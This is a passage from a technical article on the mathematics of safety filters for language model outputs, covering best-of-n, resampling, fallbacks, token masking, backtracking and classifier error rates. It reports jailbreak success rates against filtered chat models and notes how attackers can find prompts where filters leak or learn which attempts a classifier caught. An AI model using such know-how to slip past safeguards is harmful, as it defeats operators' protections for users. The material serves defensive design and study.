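to the loss per token. With a floor of 10⁻⁸ and a text of 500 tokens, the bound is 18.4/500, or 0.037. The unfiltered model's loss on ordinary web text was 2.40 per token, so even the largest possible increase would be about 1.5% of that. With a floor of 10⁻⁴ the bound is half as large.

Welbl and colleagues intended this result as a warning. If a biased classifier flagged every text that mentioned female actors, the filter would make those texts about 100 million times less likely relative to others, but add very little loss per token on long documents. They measured the loss on sentences about actors and about several ethnic groups. Best-of-4 added at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token, depending on the group. Such small, similar increases don't show that the filter treats all groups alike, because the penalty for a rejected text applies once and is averaged over all its tokens. To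 find out whether a filter suppresses a topic or a dialect, one has to count how often that topic or dialect appears in the returned answers.

### Best-of-n with and without a threshold

Best-of-n draws n candidates and returns the one with the best score. Suppose the score only says whether a candidate passes, and the system chooses at random between tied candidates. It then returns an accepted output unless all n candidates fail:

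[1 − (1 − Z)^n] · π_A + (1 − Z)^n · π_R,

where π_R is the base policy restricted to the rejected outputs and rescaled. Resampling with a limit of n tries gives the same distribution if the fallback is a randomly chosen rejected candidate. Best-of-n always uses n draws, but it can make them all at once. As n grows, the distribution approaches the conditioned distribution.

The result is very different if the system ranks candidates by a continuous penalty. Let F(c) be the probability that a draw from the base policy has a penalty of at most c. A candidate with penalty c wins if the other n − 1 candidates all have higher penalties, which has probability (1 − F(c))^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the returned distribution is

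π(y) · n · (1 − F(c(y)))^(n−1).

This formula has no threshold, so best-of-n keeps favouring lower penalties even when every candidate is safe enough. If two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, but one has a penalty at the 10th percentile of that policy's outputs and the other at the 50th, best-of-n with n = 16 is (0.9/0.5)^15, or about 6,700, times as likely to return the first, even if both are perfectly safe.

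The formula assumes that candidates never tie. If ties are possible, the probability of returning an output with penalty c is the probability that all n candidates have a penalty of at least c, minus the probability that all n have a penalty above c. The next table applies this to the earlier three-group example, with penalties of 0, 0.3 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| | Base policy | Resampling until one passes | Best-of-4, pass or fail | Best-of-2, raw penalty | Best-of-4, raw penalty |
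|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, safe | 90% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Sensitive, safe | 8% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| Unsafe | 2% | 0% | 0.000016% | 0.04% | 0.000016% |
| Average draws | 1 | 1.02 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Both versions of best-of-4 return unsafe answers equally rarely, but ranking by the raw penalty makes safe answers on sensitive subjects 800 times rarer. A builder who wants to enforce a limit should therefore apply the threshold first, then choose at random among the candidates that pass. Choosing the most helpful one instead risks safety hacking.

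Best-of-n is sometimes used to sample from the tilted distribution with little compute, and it does so exactly when penalties follow an exponential distribution. If the mean penalty is m, then 1 − F(c) = exp(−c/m), and best-of-n multiplies each probability by a constant times exp(−(n − 1)c/m), which is a tilt with λ = (n − 1)/m. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous scores, the two methods match exactly only for this distribution or a version of it shifted by a constant. Even then, the tilt can be very strong. With a mean penalty of 0.1 and n = 16, λ is 150. Scores that cluster near zero and one, like those of the reasoning guard described earlier, don't follow this distribution.

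Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that the KL divergence per token between the two methods' distributions approaches zero as the text gets longer. Their proof assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, that the reward is a sum of local scores, and that n grows exponentially with length. For a 100-token answer, an allowance of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per token would require about 22,000 candidates. The result helps explain why the two methods often behave alike, but it has little bearing on choosing among four or 16 candidates.

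Other selection rules come closer to a tilt. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study two of them in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Soft best-of-n chooses among the n candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(−λc), so with a small λ it fairly often picks candidates with higher penalties. Best-of-Poisson draws one candidate plus a random number of extra ones, then returns the best. When the scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy exceeds that of the tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats.

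Khalaf and colleagues advise restraint mainly because scores contain errors. The more candidates a system compares, the more likely the winner's score is to overstate its quality, so true quality can rise with n at first and then fall. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend ordinary best-of-n as optimal when one judges answers by pairwise comparison and tunes n properly, but they agree that this problem returns when n is too large.

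### How far best-of-n moves the model

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy has a well-known formula. For a continuous penalty, v = 1 − F(c) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. Best-of-n returns the candidate with the largest v, which has density n·v^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-n:

∫ n·v^(n−1) · [ln n + (n − 1) ln v] dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

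because the average of ln v under best-of-n is −1/n. For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 4 it is 0.64 and for n = 64 it is 3.17.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the system almost always returns the better one, so the divergence approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, and never exceeds it. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit.

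The formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence because language models have discrete outputs, some of them quite likely. One can divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each output, with lengths equal to the outputs' probabilities and ordered by penalty. Drawing a candidate is then the same as picking a random point and returning the output whose interval contains it. The formula is exact for the position of the best point, but the system returns only the output, so the point's position within the interval is lost. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.

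The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n candidates. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 this is 480δ, so the error is below 0.01 nats if every answer has a probability below about 0.00002. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. In tests with Gemma 9B, a small open model, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula gave a value well above their best estimate of the divergence at n ≈ 20 for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The same problem can arise with safety filters, since many models refuse in nearly the same words each time. If a stock refusal has the lowest penalty and a base probability of 1%, the divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, for any n.

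Because the formula overestimates the divergence, published comparisons that relied on it made best-of-n look worse than it was. Even the correct divergence does not measure safety. If Z is 0.001 for a prompt, best-of-16 stays within 1.84 nats of the base policy but returns an output the filter rejects 98% of the time. The conditioned distribution for that prompt is 6.9 nats from the base policy.

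Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with resampling until a candidate passes. They find that best-of-n improves the score more for the same divergence, while resampling improves it more for the same number of draws. By their formulas, a best-of-16 answer scores better than a fresh draw from the base policy about 94% of the time. Resampling with the same divergence does so 92% of the time and needs only 6.3 draws on average. The extra improvement from best-of-n matters when a lower penalty is always worth having, but it has no value if the aim is only to keep the penalty below a safety threshold.

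### What to return when nothing passes

A filter can refuse, give a fixed safe answer, return the least bad candidate or pass the request to another model. Einbinder and colleagues note that a gate that blocks risky responses doesn't specify what the system should generate instead. The choice among these options largely determines how well the filter works on difficult prompts.

Refusal is the safest option. Wachi and colleagues define their filter to abstain whenever no candidate passes. With a perfect classifier, such a system never returns an unsafe answer, whatever the value of Z. If the system refuses after a single failed candidate, every accepted answer also keeps its original probability, because all the rejected probability goes to the refusal. The drawback is unnecessary refusals, which would make up about two thirds of all refusals in the earlier worked example. Resampling avoids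 most of these, but each new attempt could also produce an unsafe answer that an imperfect classifier accepts.

Returning the least bad candidate always gives the user an answer, but it can defeat the filter. With a perfect classifier and a Z of 0.1, the system would return an unsafe answer 66% of the time after four tries and 19% of the time after 16. With a Z of 0.949 and four tries, it would use the fallback only about seven times in a million. A test on ordinary traffic could therefore miss the problem, while someone seeking harmful answers would look for prompts with a low Z. The rule makes more sense for harms such as rudeness, where a mildly bad answer may be better than none. Uscidda and colleagues compared fallbacks for mathematical problems and found that returning "I don't know" or continuing from the best rejected step took less computation than going back to redo earlier steps,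 but was less accurate. That ranking doesn't apply to safety, where declining to answer may be the correct result.

A fixed safe answer has the same mathematical effect as a refusal, because one prepared text receives all the probability of the failed attempts. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes two versions, a noncommittal apology and a change of subject to one of 1,087 topics that the researchers considered safe. The chatbot BlenderBot 3 also switched to a prepared reply when its classifier flagged a response, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). *Safety Game* (2025) instead includes a safe fallback among the options from the start, so an acceptable option always exists. It then chooses the most helpful mixture of answers whose risk stays within a set limit relative to the fallback.

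Many current systems pass a refused request to another model. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how developers can name up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order. If they all decline, the user receives the last refusal. The final distribution then includes the fallback models' answers, and the residual unsafe rate depends on how safe those models are. It can also depend on server traffic, because the system returns the refusal if the next fallback model is overloaded.

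The choice of fallback can also change a benchmark score a lot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5, both from tests with the safeguards on, so the gap between them comes from the fallback. For the higher score, the benchmarking company Vals AI let the weaker Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and for the lower one it counted those refusals as failures. The two methods gave much closer results on the company's overall index, 75.14% and 74.92%.

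A user who receives a fallback answer may not know that the filter intervened. In June 2026, after criticism of Fable 5's safeguards against helping develop competing AI models, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. A visible fallback lets users rephrase a harmless question or look elsewhere, but it also shows attackers which attempts the classifier caught.

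A fallback can also affect the rest of a conversation. The prepared replies in the 2020 chatbot study became part of the conversation history, so they influenced what the model wrote next. In Anthropic's system, once a fallback model has answered, later requests in the same conversation go directly to that model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but one false rejection can leave a weaker model answering many harmless questions.

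## Filtering token by token, before the output is finished

A filter that checks only finished answers discards a whole answer each time it finds a fault. Suppose half of the base policy's probability at every step falls on tokens that make the answer unacceptable. A 20-token answer then passes about once in a million attempts. A filter that checks each token as it is drawn, and redraws the bad ones, needs two draws per token on average, or 40 in total. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this gap can grow exponentially with answer length. Early checks also matter when a chat system displays text as the model writes it, because the user may read part of a harmful answer before a final check rejects it.

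Whether an answer is acceptable often depends on how it ends, but a token-level filter has to act before the ending is generated. The filter can therefore distort the distribution even if it applies its rule without error.

### Local masking

The simplest token-level filter removes the forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Many programs use this local masking to make language models write valid code or JSON, a common data format. We assume the rule is perfect, meaning it forbids a token exactly when no continuation could make the full output acceptable.

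*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three binary digits. The base policy makes each digit 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The acceptable outputs are 001, 010 and 100, which are equally likely under the base policy, so the conditioned distribution gives each a probability of 1/3.

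Local masking gives a different result. Both first digits can lead to an acceptable output, so the mask leaves each at 1/2. After a 1, it forces two zeros, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, the second digit is free and the third is forced, so 001 and 010 have probability 1/4 each. No forbidden output appears, but 100 is twice as likely as either of the others because the mask leaves the first digits equally likely, even though two acceptable outputs begin with 0 and only one begins with 1.

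The same thing can happen with a safety filter. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways, each with probability 50%. After the first opening, which agrees to a dangerous request, the base policy ends safely 1% of the time. After the second, which is more cautious, it ends safely 99% of the time. A safe ending is possible after either opening, so local masking allows both and intervenes only later. Half of the returned answers therefore start with the first opening. Under the conditioned distribution, the share is

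0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which a model had to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", which the installed version of the software no longer accepted. It gave 19.21% to the correct name, "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.20% to "matrix_power", which does something else. Under local masking, the model still usually started with "matrix", because some valid names start that way. The mask then blocked "rank", and the model had to continue with "power". The probability of "matrix_power" rose to 57.70%, while the correct name got 20.12%. If the old name was the only invalid one, conditioning would have given the correct name about 45% and "matrix_power" about 0.5%.

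### What each mask costs

The size of the distortion depends on the allowed mass α, the total probability that the base policy gives to the allowed tokens at a given step. Masking divides the chosen token's probability by α. An acceptable output of L tokens therefore has the probability

q(y) = π(y) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_L).

Conditioning divides every acceptable output's probability by the same number, Z, whereas masking divides it by the product of the allowed masses along its path, which can differ between outputs. In the three-digit example, the allowed masses are 1, 1/2 and 1/2 on the way to 100, and 1, 1 and 1/2 on the way to each of the other two outputs. Dividing 1/8 by these products gives 1/2 for 100 and 1/4 for each of the others, as before.

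Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure this cost as a KL divergence. Each mask moves the next-token distribution by −ln α, and the costs add up, so

KL(q‖π) = E_q[−ln α₁ − ln α₂ − … − ln α_L].

In the example with two openings, masking's KL divergence from the original policy is 4.61 nats after the first opening and 0.01 after the second. Masking uses each opening half the time, so its average divergence is 2.31 nats. The conditioned distribution is equally safe, with a divergence of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats.

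Reddy and colleagues argue that filtering makes models less accurate when the allowed mass, the total probability of the permitted tokens, is low. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON. The model would normally have begun with an ordinary sentence, so the allowed mass was near zero for the first few tokens. It answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It answered correctly when it first wrote an unrestricted draft and then used it to produce the JSON. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%.

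Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, dispute that masking causes such losses. An allowed mass is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't make any acceptable output less likely, including the correct answer if it is acceptable. In tests on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and output format stayed the same. For example, it raised one small model's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% on a task of joining the last letters of several names. Nguyen and colleagues trace most of the reported losses to differences in prompts and formats. The draft may therefore have helped mainly because it let the model reason before answering.

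Their argument is correct, but it doesn't remove the concern about safety filters. In the matrix example, the correct name became slightly more likely, while the wrong one became almost 300 times as likely. The same inequality also applies to unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts by mistake. Suppose that in the example with two openings, one in ten of the accepted answers after the first opening is unsafe, and none after the second. Conditioning returns an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time. Local masking with the same classifier does so 5% of the time, because it returns answers from the first opening 50 times as often.

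### The future-safety value

The exact correction uses the future-safety value V, which is the probability that an unfinished output ends acceptably if the base policy continues it. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned distribution chooses the next token a with probability

π_A(a | text so far) = π(a | text so far) · V(text so far + a) / V(text so far).

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole output cancels nearly all the values of V, because each one appears in the numerator at one step and the denominator at the next. The only ones left are V of the finished output, which is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if not, and V of the empty output, which is Z. The product is π(y) · 1[y ∈ A] / Z, which is exactly the conditioned distribution.

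In the three-digit example, V is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1. Weighting the first digit by these values gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, so all three outputs are equally likely. In the example with two openings, the values are 0.01 and 0.99, so the first opening gets its correct probability of 1%. The token-level rule for the tilted distribution, given earlier, has the same form.

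Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that local masking makes the same choice as conditioning at a given step only if every allowed token has the same future-safety value. They also show that the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is at most ln Γ, where Γ is the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. For the two openings, Γ is 99, so the bound is 4.6 nats, while the actual divergence is 1.6. A similar bound on the total variation distance, √(½ ln Γ), is useless once Γ passes about 7.4, because it then exceeds 1, the largest distance possible. These bounds are too loose to estimate the distortion in serious cases, but a large Γ is a sign that masking may distort the distribution badly.

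With an exact future-safety value, a system could sample from the conditioned distribution in one pass, without rejecting any answers. Nobody can compute that value for a real language model and a general definition of harm, so a token-level filter has to estimate it.

### Estimating safety from unfinished text

The most direct estimate comes from rollouts, in which the base policy finishes the text many times and the system counts how often the classifier accepts the result. This is slow and imprecise. With five candidate tokens, 100 rollouts each and 200 tokens still to write, the system generates 100,000 tokens to choose one. If a candidate's true chance of leading to an acceptable output is 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 of its rollouts are rejected and the filter wrongly estimates that chance as zero.

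A builder can instead do the rollouts in advance and train a scorer on them. The scorer takes an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will be acceptable, with outcomes recorded as 1 or 0. Training minimises the squared error, and the prediction that does this is the average outcome, which is V. The method would be exact with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scorer, but limited data and imperfect training leave errors. The builder also has to repeat the work for each new base model, because V depends on how that model would continue the text.

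Some developers skip this training and apply a scorer for complete texts to fragments. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only to rank complete answers can give fragments any scores at all without performing worse in training. For instance, it could score every fragment as zero and judge only complete answers correctly, and so guide only the choice of the last token. The proof concerns models trained on human preferences, but a harm classifier trained only on complete texts has the same problem, because its training doesn't determine how it should score fragments.

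Even a classifier that judges fragments well may fail to predict whether the finished output will be harmful. "Here are the steps" contains nothing harmful, but after a dangerous request it has a low future-safety value. A filter that checks only whether the text so far is harmful will let it through.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the scorer directly on fragments. If people preferred one answer to another, the scorer learns to score each beginning of the preferred answer above the beginning of the same length from the other. With enough data, the scores reflect how likely a fragment is to grow into the preferred answer. These continuations come from the preference data rather than the base policy, so the scores are not quite future-safety values. The researchers also prove that the resulting sampler has a slightly different target at each length rather than one for the whole answer.

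They compared the methods on three writing tasks and scored the results with a separate reward model. The scores below are averages over 100 answers.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Scorer trained on rollouts | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Scorer trained on complete texts | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Scorer trained on fragments | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
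| Best of 10 complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

A scorer trained on fragments did better than one trained on complete texts, but the complete-text scorer still beat ordinary sampling, so its scores for fragments were not arbitrary in practice. The rollout-trained scorer, which has the soundest theory, did worst of the guided methods. Best-of-10 was clearly ahead on two of the three tasks, but it added nine times the base model's computation. Guidance with fragment scores added 4.3 times the base computation for the small model that wrote the summaries and about half the base computation for the larger model used for dialogue. These tests measured general quality, and harmlessness was only part of one task, so they don't show which method makes the safest filter.

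### DIESEL, a reranking filter

Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, describe a safety filter that requires no new training. It compares the text with short descriptions of unwanted content, such as "violence and violent crimes". At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the five most probable next tokens and appends each one to the response so far.
2. A small embedding model turns each result into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The filter finds the highest similarity between this vector and those of the unwanted descriptions. The safety score γ is 1 minus that similarity.
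3. If even the best of the five safety scores is below 0.6, the filter stops and returns a refusal.
4. Otherwise, it calculates P + 15 · d · γ for each token, where P is the token's probability and d is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores. It appends the token with the highest total.

The factor d determines how strongly the filter intervenes. The safest of the five tokens beats the least safe one if 15d² is greater than the difference between their probabilities. When d is 0.1, a less probable safest token wins only if its probability is lower by less than 0.15. When d is above 0.26, the safest token beats the least safe one whatever their probabilities.

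This procedure adds a safety score to the probability, whereas the exact rule multiplies the probability by V. The score reflects the meaning of the text so far rather than the chance of a safe ending. The procedure also always picks the highest total, so it returns the same answer every time for a given prompt. There is no reason to expect safe answers to keep their relative odds.

DIESEL nevertheless blocked many attacks. Ganon and colleagues tested it on three open chat models with safety training, using prompts designed to defeat that training. The strongest attack succeeded 93% of the time against Llama 3 without a filter and 22% of the time with DIESEL. For the other two models, the success rate fell from 88% to 24% and from 91% to 35%. Accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks changed by at most two percentage points, and answers took 1.27 to 2.02 times as long to generate.

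Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't take back a token it has chosen. A word that seems harmless when chosen may become part of an unsafe sentence a few tokens later. The filter can then only steer the rest of the answer or stop, even if a different earlier word would have led to a good answer. They also note that vague categories such as misinformation are hard to detect by similarity alone.

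### How small errors grow

In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that a trained estimate of V can be inadequate for long outputs even if it is always within a few per cent of the truth. In their first example, the base policy writes H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and an output is acceptable if it contains no c. The conditioned distribution therefore chooses a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate of V is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a.

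Sampling with this estimate chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), about ε/4 more than one half. Over H letters, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4. This number has a standard deviation of √H/2 in the correct distribution, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. The total variation distance grows in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1. For an error of 10%, it is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

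Every output in this example is still acceptable, because the estimate correctly assigns zero to any text containing a c. The filter blocks forbidden outputs but changes the relative odds of the rest. If a safety scorer slightly favours some harmless style or viewpoint at every step, a long answer could drift far towards it in the same way.

In the second example, the estimate is accurate but one step late. The base policy writes H random binary digits, and the target is tilted towards 1s, so that each digit should be 1 with probability 73%. The estimate for a text is the correct value for that text without its latest digit. It is always within a factor of 2 of the truth, but it is the same whether the next digit is 0 or 1. The sampler therefore gets no guidance and produces 1s only half of the time, and its KL divergence from the target grows by 0.12 nats per digit. Safety scorers that need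 another word or two to detect harm have a similar weakness. Averaging over recent tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do to avoid false alarms, also delays the signal.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't build up if the estimate is consistent, meaning that the score of a text equals the average score of its possible next steps, weighted by their probability under the base policy. Such an estimate is the exact value for some slightly different target, so the sampler reproduces that target. Both examples violate this condition, and ordinary training on rollouts doesn't enforce it.

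### Going back to earlier tokens

A late score can't help choose the next token, but it can show that the previous one was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in a method called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats all possible texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root and complete outputs at the ends of the branches. At each step it either adds a token or removes the last one, at random, with these weights:

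- The weight for adding token a is π(a | text so far) · V̂(text so far + a), where V̂ is the estimate of V.
- The weight for removing the last token is V̂(text so far).

The proofs also require the walk to stay where it is half of the time.

We can see why this corrects errors by multiplying all the weights at each text by π(text so far). The weight for moving from a text to its extension is then π(extension) · V̂(extension), and so is the weight for moving back. In the long run, a random walk with symmetric weights visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete output y has only one connection, to the text without its last token, with weight π(y) · V̂(y). If the final score is exact, this weight is π(y) for an acceptable output and 0 for any other. The walk therefore visits complete outputs in proportion to the conditioned distribution, even if the estimates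 for unfinished texts are wrong.

Suppose that in the earlier example with two openings, V̂ is 0.5 for both, which makes it useless for choosing between them, and that the rest of each answer is a single step. After the first opening, the weights are 0.5 for going back and 0.01 for finishing acceptably, so the walk goes back 98% of the time. After the second, they are 0.5 and 0.99, so it finishes 66% of the time. In the long run, 1% of its visits to complete answers are to those with the first opening, exactly the same share as under conditioning.

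Rohatgi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first assumes that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and that the final score is exact. After about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). When it is, the output's distribution is as close to the target as the builder chooses, and making it closer adds few steps. The system may have to repeat the walk up to about H times to get a complete output, for a total of around H³ steps. A known modification reduces this to H². Errors no longer build up with length, though the number of steps still rises steeply with it.

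The second guarantee needs the estimates to be accurate only on average and allows errors in the final score, but it is much weaker. It needs around H⁵ steps and ensures only that most outputs typical of the target don't become too rare. It doesn't directly limit how often the walk returns a bad output, so a safety filter relying on it would still need a final check. Backtracking can't correct errors in that check, because the walk treats whatever the final classifier accepts as acceptable.

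The experiments used a faster version that stops at the first complete output, which can bias the results. In the example with two openings, this version would return the first opening 2.9% of the time, not 1%. It still did better than token-by-token sampling in most of the tests:

- On the three-letter task with a trained scorer, its outputs were closer to the correct distribution, and its advantage grew with length.
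- A second artificial task was built so that the scorer's feedback came late. Here VGB found acceptable outputs in less time.
- For sequences of matching brackets, no setting of two popular methods that filter blocks of tokens beat it on both accuracy and variety, with a similar number of calls to the base model.
- When a small language model wrote test cases for Python code, the error in the distribution of their lengths fell from 92 to 70. The variety of data types and the number of distinct test cases were about the same.
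- The last task was to write English without the letter "e". VGB had no trained scorer and used a simple formula instead, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent than those from local masking.

These benefits mostly required extra computation. The language models were small, the outputs were short, and none of the tasks involved harmful content, so the experiments support the theory but don't show that the method is practical for a large chat model.

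Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, backtracks differently. It has no trained scorer and treats any unexplored continuation as valid. When it finds forbidden tokens, it lowers its estimates for all the earlier texts on that path and randomly decides whether to keep each earlier choice. In the matrix example, it keeps the token "matrix" with probability 0.91%. This reduces the token's overall probability from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the model usually goes back and tries another name. On a set of real programs with similar naming problems, AdapTrack was up to 39% more accurate than local masking. It needs a rule that can reliably reject a partial output, which exists for programming languages but not for most kinds of harm.

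### Weighted particles

A system can also correct local masking with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several outputs at once. Each unfinished output is called a particle. At each step, the system extends every particle by one token drawn from a convenient distribution, the proposal. It then weights each particle to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, and resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

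If the proposal is local masking, the correct weight at each step is the allowed mass α. A particle's final weight is the product α₁ · α₂ · … · α_L, which cancels the product that masking divided by. In the three-digit example, each particle that ends as 100 has a final weight of 1/4, and every other particle has 1/2. Multiplying these weights by the masked probabilities, 1/2 for 100 and 1/4 for each other output, gives 1/8 every time, so the outputs are equally likely again.

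The correction is exact only as the number of particles approaches infinity. With the two openings, a single particle uses the first one 50% of the time. If the system draws several particles, weights them at the end and picks one in proportion to its weight, the figure falls to 26% with two particles, 7.4% with four and 1.7% with eight. Most of the remaining error comes from cases in which every particle started with the first opening, because resampling can't bring back the second once no particle has it.

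A better proposal reduces the number of particles needed. In June 2026, Dang and colleagues introduced two proposals for rules that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads one token at a time and moves between a limited number of states. The first proposal forbids any token that can't lead to a valid output within the length limit. Ordinary local masking can allow such tokens, so a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of space to close them.

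The second proposal also estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. They can calculate exactly how likely this simpler model is to satisfy the rule. This gives an approximate future-safety value without any rollouts for that particular rule. The particle weights then correct for the differences between the two models.

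The table shows their results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The first task was to write database queries in SQL, and the second was to write function calls, the structured requests that let a model use other software.

| Proposal | SQL accuracy, 1 particle | SQL accuracy, 4 particles | SQL accuracy, 8 particles | Valid function calls, 4 particles | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
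| Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 95.3% | 1.08× |
| Masking with length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 100% | 1.10× |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 100% | 3.1× to 10.2× |

The last column compares each method with unrestricted generation, and the range in the bottom row reflects the size of the hidden Markov model. Taking the length limit into account removed all invalid function calls with almost no overhead. Using 16 particles with local masking raised the share of valid calls only slightly, to 95.4%.

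The hidden Markov model gave the worst SQL results with one particle, when resampling can't correct its errors, and the best with four. For function calls, the largest version reached 70.5% accuracy with four particles, while local masking reached 69.7% with 16. But each token took about ten times as long, so using a quarter of the particles did not necessarily save computation.

Rohatgi and colleagues point out that particle methods typically don't go back to earlier tokens and have no guarantee for a fixed amount of computation. It is an open question whether they could match the guarantees for backtracking. Particle methods have the advantage that a system can extend all the particles in parallel, while a backtracking walk has to take its steps in order.

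The new proposals need exact rules, which are available to a safety filter mainly when it restricts the form of the output. An automaton can stop an agent from calling a forbidden function or writing a banned word, but it can't recognise whether an explanation of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. A filter for that kind of harm still depends on a learned scorer for unfinished text, though a builder can use particles or backtracking to reduce the effect of the scorer's errors.

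## How classifier errors change what is accepted

Resampling, backtracking and weighted particles are all meant to sample from the base policy restricted to outputs the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts some unsafe outputs, even a perfect sampler will return them. How often this happens depends partly on what the system does after a rejection.

### The residual unsafe rate

For a given prompt, let u be the probability that the base policy's answer is unsafe, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate. A single draw is unsafe and accepted with probability um, and safe and accepted with probability (1 − u)(1 − f). The acceptance probability is the sum of the two:

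Z = um + (1 − u)(1 − f).

By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are unsafe is

r = um / Z.

The same result is easier to use in the form of odds:

r/(1 − r) = u/(1 − u) × m/(1 − f).

The filter multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by m/(1 − f), whatever those odds were before. In the earlier worked example, m is 10% and f is 3.4%, so the factor is about 0.10. The odds fall from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 470, which gives the residual rate of 0.21%.

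Now suppose the same classifier filters answers to a prompt on which 90% of draws are unsafe and 10% are ordinary safe answers. It still accepts 10% of the unsafe answers and 99% of the ordinary safe ones, so Z = 0.09 + 0.099 = 0.189. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.9 to 1, and 47.6% of the accepted answers are unsafe. How often a user receives one depends on the number of tries:

| Tries before refusing | Unsafe answer | Safe answer | Refusal |
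|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 24.4% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 41.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| No limit | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0% |

A system that refuses after one rejection returns an unsafe answer with probability um. Retrying until the classifier accepts an answer divides this probability by Z. In the worked example, 1/Z is 1.05, so retrying makes almost no difference. On the difficult prompt, 1/Z is 5.3, so retrying makes an unsafe answer 5.3 times as likely, because each rejection leads to another draw that may be unsafe and missed by the classifier.

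A classifier that is adequate on one prompt can therefore be inadequate on another. Suppose the limit on unsafe answers is 0.5%. In the worked example, a miss rate of up to 24% meets this limit even with unlimited retries. On the difficult prompt, the miss rate can be at most 0.56% if the system refuses after one rejection, and at most 0.055% if it retries until it accepts an answer.

Refusing has a drawback too, because every false rejection then loses a good answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that filtering a software-repair agent's repairs lowered the share of issues it resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt. Filtering helped when the agent had more attempts.

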